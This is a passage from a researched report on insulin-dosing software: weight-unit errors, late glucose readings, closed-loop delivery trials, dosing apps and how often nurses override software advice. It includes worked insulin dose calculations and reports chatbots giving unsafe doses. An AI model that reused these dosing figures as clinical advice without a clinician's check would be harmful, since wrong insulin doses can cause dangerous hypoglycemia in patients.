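1,800 ÷ 70.4 ≈ 25.6 mg/dL per unit

(250 − 140) ÷ 25.6 ≈ 4.3 units of correction

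11.7 + 4.3 = 16 units

The error raises the 7-unit injection to 16 units. Both parts of the dose are proportional to weight, so the whole dose is multiplied by 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram. The patient still responds at about 56 mg/dL per unit, so the 9 extra units could in theory lower glucose by about 500 mg/dL. The actual fall would be smaller, for the reasons given earlier, but the patient would be in serious danger even after eating lunch. The basal dose would also be 35 units instead of 16. A program that adjusts to each day's readings would correct some of this tomorrow, after the patient has already had today's lunch dose.

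A nurse who sees only "16 units" has little reason to object, because these rules would give that dose to a patient who really weighed 176 kg. The nurse would probably object on seeing "176 kg" recorded for a patient of ordinary build.

Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, analyzed 1,291 weight-related reports from Pennsylvania hospitals, covering all drugs. Of these, 300 involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. Three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, but only 11 caused harm. One report concerned insulin. Emergency staff estimated the weight of a patient with ketoacidosis at 85 kg and started an infusion of 10 units an hour. The patient's glucose dropped from 484 to 146 mg/dL. Staff stopped the infusion but had to restart it because the ketoacidosis had not resolved. In intensive care, the patient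 turned out to weigh 66 kg. Reports like these can't show how common the errors are, because staff can't report errors they don't notice.

Software can catch some of these errors too. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a hospital that replaced all its scales with metric-only ones and still had mix-ups. The hospital then added alerts for weights that differed sharply from earlier ones or implied an extreme body mass index. Someone 1.75 m tall and 176 kg would have an index of 57, so such an alert would probably have stopped the 16-unit dose.

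### Late readings

Even a correct glucose reading goes out of date. In *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*, Juneja, Roudebush and colleagues (2009) reviewed 4,588 intensive-care patients whose nurses used GlucoStabilizer, a program that recalculates the insulin infusion from hourly readings, with a target of 80–110 mg/dL. Severe hypoglycemia occurred 254 times, in 4.25% of patients. In 170 of those episodes (67%), the researchers estimated that glucose had fallen below 40 mg/dL while a reading was overdue.

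In one example, a patient's glucose is 110 at noon and 31 at 1:20, when the nurse next measures it. If it fell steadily, it passed 40 at about 1:10. A check at 12:55, when the program's reminder sounds, would have found about 54. The program would then have used the formula (100 − 54) × 0.4 and called for about 18 mL of concentrated intravenous dextrose.

The 67% comes from a model with a constant rate of fall, and three of the authors had royalties from the program, so they had a reason to blame late readings rather than bad doses. They estimated that even with punctual readings, 2.0% of patients would still have had severe hypoglycemia. Glucose sometimes dropped too fast for hourly checks to catch. Current glucose targets also leave more time to catch a fall. At the study's assumed rate of 0.9 mg/dL a minute, glucose takes about 78 minutes to fall from 110 to 40 mg/dL, but more than two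 hours to fall from 160.

Shulman, Finney and colleagues (2007), in *Tight glycaemic control*, followed 50 ventilated patients in a London unit that also used dosing software. For the median patient, 47% of readings were off schedule, yet the timing of readings explained almost none of the variation in how much time patients spent in range. This is compatible with Juneja and colleagues' findings, because a patient can spend a normal share of the day in range and still have one dangerous hour. Shulman and colleagues also found that nurses had often not measured glucose frequently enough before severe lows.

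However, late readings are a weak argument for checking every dose. The noon dose in the example was reasonable when the nurse confirmed it. The harm came an hour later, when there was no dose on the screen to approve. The patient needed someone to return on time for the next reading, and the nurses in Juneja's hospitals were sometimes late even with an alarm to remind them.

### Facts with no field to enter them in

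In Shulman's unit, the nurse entered the latest glucose reading and the current insulin rate, and the program compared the reading with the previous one. If glucose had fallen from 108 to 79 mg/dL at 6 units an hour, the program recommended 5 units an hour, a sensible reduction for a patient on a steady tube feed. If the feed had stopped ten minutes earlier, that rate could be far too high, but the program still recommended it because the nurse had nowhere to enter the change. Interrupted feeding was a common cause of the unit's 14 episodes of severe hypoglycemia.

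A larger sample comes from the NICE-SUGAR trial, which also used a computerized protocol. Juneja and colleagues cite a review of its first 100 hypoglycemic events, which attributed 24% to reduced nutrition, 16% to false glucose readings, and 37% to clinicians who had not followed the program or had measured glucose too rarely. These figures support both checking the program's doses and following it more closely. Some 40% of the events began with something the program could not detect from its inputs, and nearly as many might not have happened if staff had followed its instructions.

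Some developers have added a field for feeding. STAR, the New Zealand system described earlier, calculates insulin and nutrition together. But someone still has to update the field when the feed stops, and no form can cover everything a nurse might learn at the bedside, such as a patient's remark that hospital food makes them sick.

### Patients outside the scope

A program tested only on people who were not pregnant will still calculate a dose for a pregnant patient unless its developers built in a block, and the output will look the same as it does for the kind of patient it was tested on.

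A milder version of the problem appeared when GLUCOSE's developers tested it on heart-surgery patients from other hospitals. Based on the error figures in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, it still did better than the treating clinicians, but its advantage shrank by about two-thirds. These were the kind of patients it was built for, and a patient with a different illness would resemble those in its training records even less.

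Clinicians also find unusual patients hard to dose. They often know that a patient is unusual, which is a reason to measure glucose sooner or call a specialist, but less clearly a reason to think their own dose would be better than the software's.

### From "binding" to "guiding" in Oslo

After seeing patients harmed, one intensive care unit changed its rule about who makes dosing decisions. In *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit*, Alm-Kruse, Bull and Laake (2008) describe a pocket-sized paper algorithm that their Oslo hospital introduced in 2006, with a blood glucose target of about 80–110 mg/dL. The share of readings in that range rose from 33% to 46%, but the share of patients with severe hypoglycemia also rose, from 2.4% (12 of 494) to 8.9% (40 of 448).

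The algorithm's rules were part of the problem. It allowed four hours between readings once glucose was normal, which proved too long. It also treated a 50% drop between readings as a warning sign, and this rule worked worst for the patients whom nurses measured most often. If successive readings are 180, 125, 85 and 60, no single drop is much more than 30%, so the rule never applies, even though glucose has fallen by two-thirds and a nurse looking at all four readings would be alarmed.

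The unit then shortened the interval to two hours at most unless glucose was truly stable, and encouraged nurses to compare the algorithm's answer with their own assessment. Alm-Kruse and colleagues describe the algorithm's status as changing from "binding" to "guiding". Inexperienced nurses had tended to embrace the algorithm more than experienced ones, so the new approach was a bigger change for them.

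The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Alm-Kruse and colleagues report no results from after the change, so their paper can't show whether nurses' judgment reduced hypoglycemia. Nurses also took almost three times as many readings a month under the algorithm, which would reveal previously missed lows, although the share of readings that were severely low also rose, from 0.09% to 0.25%. The lower target probably caused much of the increase. Before the algorithm, nurses had deliberately kept patients toward the top of the old range because they feared hypoglycemia. Given what NICE-SUGAR found a year later, that looks like a better choice than the lower target.

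### General chatbots as a source of doses

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has no required fields and no defined scope. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies, and it will usually answer a question about insulin from whatever the user types. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which physicians' use of AI surged during 2026, with many using it for clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy.

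The most relevant independent test concerns insulin still acting from an earlier injection. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from imaginary caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes and glucose between 250 and 400 mg/dL. They counted a potential safety failure whenever a chatbot advised an immediate correction dose without adequately warning about insulin already given. When the question included only the basic facts, the failure rate ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's ordinary chat version. Failures were very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal.

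So the models could use the missing fact, but they often advised insulin without asking for it. The study did not test clinicians, and a nurse would probably write a fuller question than a worried parent. But a nurse who forgets to mention the 11 a.m. injection could also get advice that ignores it.

Murphy and colleagues at the University of Utah used the records of 60 patients with gestational diabetes to compare ChatGPT's insulin doses with clinicians', in an abstract in *Oral Concurrent Session 2* (2026). ChatGPT's starting dose averaged 13.3 units a day more than the clinicians'. Two to three weeks later, the clinicians had raised their doses to about the level ChatGPT first proposed. Patients might reach their glucose goals sooner on ChatGPT's advice, as the researchers suggest, but none of them took the higher dose at the start. Starting low also lets clinicians see how each patient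 responds before giving more.

Wrong carbohydrate estimates can also cause dosing errors. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* converted the chatbots' estimation errors into theoretical insulin errors. At one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 10-gram overestimate adds one unit, which would lower the 80 kg patient's glucose by another 56 mg/dL. Overestimates of more than 10 grams were uncommon for all four chatbots.

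Tests with other drugs have found worse results. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes mistakes by OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, including a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys and got confident answers that varied widely and were not reproducible. Poor kidney function also changes how much insulin a patient needs. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review, predicts that errors will cluster in patients who have declining kidney function, are undergoing surgery or are taking steroids, because training data for them are sparse. However, the review found few rigorous tests of chatbots on diabetes drugs.

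Extra training on medical records helps language models recommend treatment, but some of their recommendations may still be risky. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations from models trained this way. They scored most of them highly, but 32 were judged potentially risky by at least one endocrinologist.

However, Harp, summarizing a study for the site JournalFeed, reports that ChatGPT-4o and Claude-3.0, both since replaced by newer models, calculated children's drug doses faster and more accurately than experienced nurses. This is consistent with Healey's result, because chatbots can be good at calculating from the facts in a question but poor at identifying missing ones.

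The drug-dosing study with the most alarming headline comes from Doximity, which sells clinical AI to hospitals and so has a stake in the result. In October 2026, the company announced that medication errors were widespread in general AI models and that its own dose-verification tool did better, according to Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, reports that the company is making reliability a major part of its pitch against competitors. The independent tests are a better guide, and they support not letting chatbots set insulin doses without a check. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which studied a chatbot that explains glucose readings to patients, did not test dosing but likewise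 concludes that dose adjustment should stay with clinicians.

### Whether the checker can see the error

The main objection to relying on a check is that it helps only if the person checking can see that something is wrong. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, a physician entered a patient's weight as 160 kg instead of 160 pounds, and the pharmacy prepared a clot-dissolving drug for that weight. The nurses did the check the hospital asked of them, but they verified the dose against the same wrong weight, and the patient bled into the chest.

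*A weighty mistake*, a case on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, describes a 25-pound child whose weight a triage nurse recorded as 25 kg. Nobody else in the emergency department noticed the error, but the child's mother, a medical student, caught it after four overdoses of an antibiotic. In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a physician's assistant questioned a charted weight of 13.2 kg during an operation because the child had weighed 6 kg at the last office visit. Both the mother and the assistant had information from outside the chart.

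Recalculating the dose from the program's own inputs gives a checker no such information and would have confirmed the 16 units. It would also add errors, since Rosen's nurses got one case in six wrong when they worked through a protocol by hand. A conflict between the two answers should prompt a second look, not an automatic override, but most conflicts would be false alarms, and nurses would learn to ignore them.

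Defenders of the check can answer that they want the nurse to look at the patient, the meter, the weight and the feeding pump, not to repeat the arithmetic. That is convincing for wrong weights and stopped feeds, which the nurse can see at the bedside. It is less convincing when a learned system makes a mistake about a complicated patient, because the nurse may have nothing to compare the dose with. Gitau adds that clinicians who hand over routine work may gradually lose the skill they need to recognize a bad answer, so a check that works at first may fail years later. Ashoo cites a growing body of research in which physicians often miss errors in AI-generated medical information.

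Checking also takes time. The two Vanderbilt units together ran about 164 dose calculations a day, so one extra minute on each would take almost three hours of nursing time daily. If nurses used that minute to compare every typed reading with the meter, they would find about nine mismatches a day, most of them harmless. A cable from the meter to the computer would catch those mismatches without taking nursing time, and nurses could use the minute to find out whether the patient has eaten.

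## The case for letting software dose within set limits

Some developers of automatic insulin systems would remove the step in which a clinician confirms each dose. They think a clinician who approves nearly every dose, as physicians did in the iNCDSS trial, delays treatment without making it much safer. The software would dose on its own within fixed limits, while clinicians would still choose the patients, set the glucose targets and handle exceptions.

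In *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery for Glycemic Control in Noncritical Care*, Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2018) accept that advisory systems improve glucose control in hospitals, but object that busy staff still have to operate them. People who inject insulin at home wait much longer for dose changes. Eran Atlas, chief executive of the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, complains in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* (2026) that sensors now track glucose continuously while doses change only "months apart".

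### How automatic delivery works

An automatic delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that connects them. The sensor sits under the skin and gives a reading every one to five minutes, while an ordinary ward typically takes three to five readings a day (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*). The program predicts glucose levels, then raises, lowers or suspends the background flow of insulin. UCSF's *Tidepool's diabetes management tool receives 510k clearance* describes an app called Tidepool Loop that works this way. Engineers call this a closed loop because each dose affects the readings that determine the next one.

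Suppose the sensor reads 200 mg/dL in the 80 kg patient from the earlier examples, whose glucose falls by 56 mg/dL per unit. A simplified prediction subtracts the remaining effect of earlier insulin. With 1 unit still acting, it gives:

200 − (1 × 56) = 144 mg/dL

That is a little above a target of, say, 126, so the program adds about 0.3 units. With 2.5 units still acting, the result is:

200 − (2.5 × 56) = 60 mg/dL

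The program now suspends insulin even though the current reading of 200 is high. A nurse who looked only at that reading might well give a correction dose. Real programs also account for how fast glucose is changing.

The limits are simple rules on top of this. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a system that recalculates the dose every five minutes. It never delivers background insulin at more than three times the preset rate, and it stops when glucose falls below 79 mg/dL. If the example patient needs 16 units of background insulin a day, the preset rate is about 0.67 units an hour and the cap is 2 units an hour. An hour at the cap would give about 1.3 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 75 mg/dL. That could be dangerous, but it is much less than the 9 units that the weight error in the earlier example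 added in one injection.

The cap will be wrong if the number someone enters at the start is wrong. For example, if the preset rate were based on a weight in pounds recorded as kilograms, the cap would rise to 4.4 units an hour.

Software that calculates a dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day. A nurse who spent 30 seconds confirming each one would need 2.4 hours a day for one patient, so requiring confirmation would in practice mean going back to a few doses a day.

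Meals are the hardest part to automate. In a hybrid system, such as the one Ma and colleagues used, a person still gives the mealtime dose. A fully automatic system responds late because it waits for glucose to rise, and insulin under the skin then takes time to work. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviews a first trial of a newer program, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. The trial suggests that the program may meet glucose targets even when users do not announce meals.

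### Trials in hospital patients

Bally and colleagues tested a fully automatic system on general wards in Bern and Cambridge in 2016 and 2017. They randomly assigned 136 adults with type 2 diabetes to the system or to usual care, for up to 15 days or until discharge. The program received each patient's weight and previous daily insulin dose, but no information about meals. Doctors treating the control group dosed from finger-prick readings and could not see the sensor data.

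Boughton, Bally and colleagues then ran a similar trial in patients on tube or intravenous feeding (*Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*, 2019). More recently, Ma and colleagues randomized 49 surgical patients with type 2 or other non-type 1 diabetes in Wuhan to a hybrid system or an ordinary insulin pump. The table gives time in range for each trial.

| Trial | Patients | Automatic dosing | Comparison group | Target range (mg/dL) |
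|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bally and colleagues | 136 on general wards | 65.8% | 41.5% | 100–180 |
| Boughton and colleagues | 43 on tube or intravenous feeding | 68% | 36% | 100–180 |
| Ma and colleagues | 49 having planned surgery | 76.4% | 61.2% | 70–180 |

The gain in time in range in Bally's trial was 24.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.6 to 30.0), or almost six hours a day. Neither group had severe hypoglycemia, and both received similar amounts of insulin. The system kept glucose in range 74.0% of the time overnight and 61.9% by day, a difference one would expect because the program detects a meal only when glucose rises.

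These time-in-range figures come from the same sensors that controlled the dosing, so a faulty sensor could make the system look better than it was. But finger-prick readings showed the same pattern. They averaged 175 mg/dL before lunch with automatic dosing and 227 mg/dL under usual care, and they detected 3 episodes below 63 mg/dL with automatic dosing and 9 without it.

Doctors in the control group could not use the sensor's readings, so the sensor itself could also explain part of the gain, though probably not most of it. Olsen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of six trials in which sensors without automatic dosing raised time in range by about 7 points. Ma's trial tests the automation more directly because both groups wore the same pump and sensor, and the gain was still 15 points. However, it was a small pilot, and six of its authors work for the company whose platform stored the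 data.

The feeding trial is the best answer to the worry that tube feeds may stop without anyone telling the software. A closed loop can cut the insulin as soon as the sensor shows glucose falling, even without information about the feed. *Closed-loop management of inpatient hyperglycemia* reports that patients in this trial spent about eight more hours a day in range, with no increase in hypoglycemia. The protection is partial because insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops.

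None of the three trials compared automatic dosing with an advisory system, so they can't show that removing the confirmation step caused the benefit. They are also too small to rule out rare harm. None of Bally's 70 patients on automatic dosing had severe hypoglycemia, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### Dose changes sent straight to the patient

The FDA has extended clearance of automatic pump systems from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2. Bellini reports that three systems had that clearance by mid-October 2026, and a fourth, twiist, followed within days. But about 85% of insulin users in the United States inject their insulin. Software can change the dose on their phones, and they give themselves the injection.

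The main randomized evidence for this approach concerns d-Nav, a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes about once a week without a clinician's approval. NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from England's health-guidance body, summarizes the 2019 trial by Bergenstal and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to receive support from health professionals, either alone or with a handheld d-Nav device. After six months, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and 0.3 without it, and rates of hypoglycemia were similar.

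Clinicians kept a good deal of control over d-Nav. They enter the starting doses and, according to the company, a total daily dose above which the app stops making changes. ADCES's *d-Nav by Hygieia* explains that if a glucose reading is low, the app recommends no dose and the user follows the clinician's guidance. Muoio adds in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* that the company's small team of health professionals works alongside the program. The trial therefore supports software with professional backup, but it can't show how well the software would do alone. In a British pilot that NICE describes, 19 of 122 people dropped out for reasons related to not being able to use the device correctly.

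DreaMed's MODI gives clinicians less control. The FDA cleared it in September 2026 through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without mealtime insulin. It calculates dose changes from sensor readings and the injections that the patient logs. The clinician who prescribes it does not have to set any starting limits or approve any change.

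MODI's combination of a continuous sensor and no setup by a clinician seems to be new. The Jerusalem Post goes further and calls it the first cleared technology of its kind for people who inject, which needs qualifying. *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service* (Caffrey, 2019) reports that the FDA cleared d-Nav's phone app in February 2019, and that its maker claimed at the time to send doses for every type of insulin regimen directly to patients.

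Neither Pennic nor The Jerusalem Post reports a maximum dose or the studies that the FDA considered. DreaMed's published evidence is limited. The company's announcement, *DreaMed’s MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026), reports results from one hospital in Ljubljana. Average HbA1c fell by 0.38 percentage points, and clinically significant hypoglycemia stayed low. People who began with less than 70% of their time in range gained 7.5 points. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or mention a control group, and people who join a study when their glucose is high often improve anyway.

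DreaMed Diabetes is still enrolling people in a larger safety trial, *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*. It plans to have 102 people use the app for 13 weeks, again without a control group. The trial excludes anyone taking more than 128 units of long-acting insulin a day or more than 79 units in one mealtime injection. The cleared product may have different limits.

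A trial of a different program provides better evidence that such programs can work. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports that, for 16 weeks, 30 people either followed the program's weekly advice or adjusted their own doses. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the program, and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it. Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin, funded the trial.

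The case for removing the clinician is weaker here than for a closed loop, because a clinician could approve one dose change a week but not 288 doses a day. Supporters reply that in practice nobody approves weekly changes. Experts whom NICE consulted noted that many patients get advice on their dose only at clinic reviews every 6 or 12 months. If that is the alternative, a weekly change from a reasonably good program is probably an improvement.

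### When the sensor or pump fails

A closed loop depends on equipment that sometimes stops. In Bally's trial, the sensor supplied readings 96% of the time, and the loop ran for 99% of that. The average patient therefore spent about nine hours of an eight-day stay without automatic control. These patients had no long-acting insulin, so a disconnected pump would have left them without any insulin within hours. Interruptions can also lead to hypoglycemia. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in 26 people on dialysis in which the only episode of severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period happened while the program was not running.

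A wrong reading can be worse than a missing one. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the program gives too much insulin, and the rule that suspends insulin also fails because it relies on the same reading. The cap on the rate still limits the harm. An occasional finger-prick test does too, and Olsen and colleagues want hospitals to keep using their own meters to validate sensor readings when indicated.

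### Monitoring and loss of skill

Even with these protections, someone has to step in when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to monitor the machine. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge noted that their attention fades within about half an hour when little happens. If the machine also decides faster than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

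This is a serious objection to automatic dosing, but it also applies to advisory systems, because a nurse who confirms one correct dose after another is also monitoring for a rare error. Supporters of automatic dosing can say that their designs at least do not rely on the nurse to catch every error, which is why those designs need caps and alarms.

Like Gitau, Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skill, and noted that they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. Hospital staff would have to take over regularly. Eight of Bally's 70 patients had to come off the system temporarily for surgery or other procedures, and someone had to manage their glucose in the meantime.

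Many general wards arguably have little skill to lose, since patients under usual care in Bally's trial spent less than half their time in range. This is less reassuring about diabetes specialists, who also need practice because the ward would call them if the system failed. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift, or else train on a simulator. For insulin, the simulator seems better because, if the trials are right, patients would have worse glucose control whenever staff dosed by hand for practice.

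### Patients outside the trials, and what clinicians still decide

Bally's patients were sicker than those in many diabetes trials, with 43% admitted for sepsis and 19 on dialysis. But the trial excluded people with type 1 diabetes, pregnant women, and anyone whose illness or medication might interfere with the study. Ma and colleagues excluded people with severe heart failure or major surgical complications. They also removed the devices before each operation, so their results do not cover dosing in the operating room.

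Olsen and colleagues, a panel of 26 specialists, limit their advice to adults who are not critically ill. They would let patients who already use an automatic system at home keep using it in hospital if they can manage it safely, with staff reassessing this at every contact. They say a diabetes specialist should be involved when a new patient starts on one. They advise against these systems in ketoacidosis, or when the patient is too drowsy or confused to take part in diabetes care. Much of this advice rests on expert opinion because few trials exist.

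Clinicians would therefore still decide who is suitable, what glucose target to use, which starting numbers to enter and when to stop, whatever further oversight the law requires. A closed loop can respond within minutes when a patient's needs change, but a program such as UVA's, which bases its weekly advice on the previous two weeks, may be slow to adjust. DreaMed's safety trial excludes people taking steroid tablets or injections. A doctor who prescribes steroids to someone using MODI has to decide whether that person should keep following the app, and who will lower the insulin dose when the steroids stop.

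## How often clinicians override insulin advice, and with what result

People who want clinicians to follow the software's insulin doses by default expect most overrides to be unnecessary and some to be harmful. Those who want clinicians to check every dose expect overrides to stop errors before they reach the patient. Those who would let the software dose within set limits expect useful overrides to be so rare that patients would lose little if nobody confirmed the doses.

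Several hospitals have counted how often clinicians override insulin advice, but the counts are hard to interpret because researchers have rarely examined whether the doses clinicians accepted were right.

### The LOGIC-2 trial

LOGIC-Insulin, the software later used in TGC-Fast, is an advisory system for intensive care. It uses a patient's glucose readings, earlier insulin doses, nutrition and steroid treatment to recommend an infusion rate and when to take the next reading.

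In *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2017), Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,550 adults in Leuven, Hasselt and Amsterdam to this software or to nurses who set the rate and timing themselves under local guidelines. The blood glucose target was 80–110 mg/dL in the two Belgian hospitals and 90–145 mg/dL in Amsterdam.

| | Software (777 patients) | Nurses without it (773 patients) |
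|---|---|---|
| Time in range (median) | 67.0% | 47.1% |
| Average glucose | 111 mg/dL | 119 mg/dL |
| Patients with severe hypoglycemia | 7 (0.9%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Readings below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Average time between readings | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Insulin per day (median) | 32 units | 27 units |
| Deaths within 90 days | 11.5% | 11.7% |

The trial's main outcome was a penalty score from 0 to 100 that rises as readings move further outside the target. The median score was 10.8 with the software and 17.1 without it. Patients treated with the software spent almost five more hours a day in range. The groups differed by only two patients in severe hypoglycemia, which could easily be chance, and the trial was not designed to detect a difference in deaths.

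The gain may have come partly from more frequent testing. Patients in the software group had about ten glucose readings a day instead of eight, so nurses had more chances to correct a wrong rate. The benefit also depended on the nurses' existing practice. In Leuven, where the software was modeled on local practice, average glucose was 109 mg/dL with nurses and 106 with the program. In Amsterdam it was 150 with nurses and 134 with the program. Dubois and colleagues suggest that nurses tend to be lenient near the top of a wide target range. By the American Diabetes Association's current range for intensive care, 140–180 mg/dL, the Amsterdam nurses' average would be on target and the software's slightly low.

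Nurses followed about 98% of the software's roughly 20,900 recommendations. They made 240 minor overrides, which changed the insulin rate by less than 1 unit an hour, and 147 major ones, which changed it by 1 unit or more. Nurses overrode 3.5% of recommendations in Amsterdam, 2.0% in Leuven and 1.3% in Hasselt. Dubois and colleagues report that 14 of the 147 major overrides were justified, and that nurses made only 2 of those 14 to avoid hypoglycemia.

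If the count of 14 is accurate, one override was justified for every 1,500 recommendations. At 30 seconds per confirmation, the hospitals used about 12 hours of nursing time for each justified override. Supporters of automatic dosing could cite this as strong evidence for their view. Someone who wants a check on every dose could answer that preventing a coma is worth 12 hours of nursing time.

### Who decides that an override was justified

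Dubois and colleagues do not say who judged the overrides, what standard they applied, or whether they knew how each patient had fared afterwards. They define a major override only by the size of the change in units per hour. This is an odd measure because the median patient in the software group received only about 1.3 units an hour. Cutting that rate by 0.9 units an hour would remove about two-thirds of the patient's insulin but count as a minor override, while lowering a rate from 15 units an hour to 14 would count as a major one. Dubois and colleagues do not assess the 240 minor overrides.

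Van Herpe, Mesotten and colleagues describe an earlier trial of the same software, LOGIC-1, in *LOGIC-Insulin Algorithm–Guided Versus Nurse-Directed Blood Glucose Control During Critical Illness*. The trial enrolled 300 patients in Leuven in 2011, and nurses made 25 major overrides. Van Herpe and colleagues write that one "was justified to avoid hypoglycemia". They explain the other 24 by circumstances missing from the software's data, such as a change in nutrition that nobody had entered or a disconnected insulin line.

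Those sound like good reasons. A nurse who lowers the insulin because the feed has changed is doing what supporters of a check want. Perhaps Van Herpe and colleagues would agree and used "justified" for only one kind of reason. But if the LOGIC-2 team used the word as narrowly, many of the 133 major overrides not classed as justified may also have been sensible. The number of sensible major overrides could then range from 14 to 147, or from one in 1,500 recommendations to one in 140.

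It would also help to have the overrides reviewed by people with no stake in the answer. Van Herpe designed the software and is an inventor on a related patent with two colleagues, and all three co-wrote LOGIC-2. The classification may still be right, but each override classified as unjustified makes the software look better.

Nurses can also stop using a program without overriding it. For 80 of the 777 patients in the software group (10.3%), staff went more than eight hours without using the software. In LOGIC-1, similar gaps arose when staff accidentally switched patients to the nurses' own protocol. Nurses receive no advice during these gaps, so the gaps do not lower the acceptance rate.

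### Nine thousand overrides at Vanderbilt

In a much larger count, published in 2011, Vanderbilt University researchers found that nurses there had overridden 9,075 of 179,452 recommended doses, or 5.1%. The nurses gave less insulin than the program advised in 83.4% of the overrides (about 7,600) and more in the rest (about 1,500).

Patients had less hypoglycemia but more hyperglycemia after reduced doses than after doses given as advised. The simplest explanation is that the nurses feared hypoglycemia and accepted higher glucose to avoid it. The nurses in Oslo who kept patients near the top of the old target range seem to have made the same choice.

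The Vanderbilt researchers also found that nurses reacted more to the size of a dose than to the patient's trend. Suppose a program advises 9 units an hour for two patients. The first patient's rate has climbed from 7 to 8 to 9 over a day while glucose stayed near 150 mg/dL, so this patient has become less sensitive to insulin and the new rate is a small step. The second patient's rate has jumped from 4 to 9 in an hour, although glucose is already falling. A nurse who judged only by the size of the dose would cut both rates, even though only the second patient's history justifies a cut.

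A nurse who does this is not showing automation bias, at least for large doses. The check might catch a tenfold error, but it would miss the 5 units an hour recommended for a patient in Shulman's London unit whose tube feed had just stopped, because 5 units an hour is an ordinary rate.

### Why glucose after an override can mislead

Clinicians override insulin advice more often in unusual patients, whose glucose would have been harder to control whatever dose they received. Because of this confounding, comparing glucose after overrides with glucose after accepted doses is an unreliable way to judge overrides.

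An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a program recommends 10,000 doses, 9,000 for stable patients and 1,000 for unstable ones. The recommended dose leads to hypoglycemia in 1% of cases for stable patients and 10% for unstable ones. An override halves the risk in both groups. Nurses override 200 doses for stable patients and 400 for unstable ones.

| | Doses given as advised | Followed by hypoglycemia | Overridden doses | Followed by hypoglycemia |
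|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable patients | 8,800 | 88 (1%) | 200 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Unstable patients | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All patients | 9,400 | 148 (1.6%) | 600 | 21 (3.5%) |

In the bottom row, overriding looks more than twice as dangerous as following the advice, even though every override in the example made hypoglycemia less likely.

At Vanderbilt, by contrast, hypoglycemia was less common when nurses reduced the dose, which makes biological sense because less insulin causes fewer lows. The hyperglycemia is harder to interpret. Programs tend to recommend large doses when glucose is high or the patient responds poorly to insulin, and nurses were reacting to large doses. Many of those patients would probably have had high glucose at the next reading even with the full dose. The reduced doses presumably made the hyperglycemia worse, but a simple comparison cannot show by how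 much.

Researchers can partly address this by comparing overrides with accepted doses in patients who had the same glucose, trend and recommended dose. But they cannot match patients on facts missing from the record. For example, a nurse might cut a dose because the patient looked gray and refused breakfast. Those signs made the patient unusual and led to the override, but the database doesn't include them.

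In LOGIC-2, Dubois and colleagues randomly assigned patients to insulin dosing by software or by nurses, and nurses in the software group chose which recommendations to override. The software with those overrides kept glucose in range better than nurses without it. Because the overrides were not randomized, the trial can't show whether the software would have done better or worse if the nurses had followed every recommendation.

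### Acceptance rates in other systems

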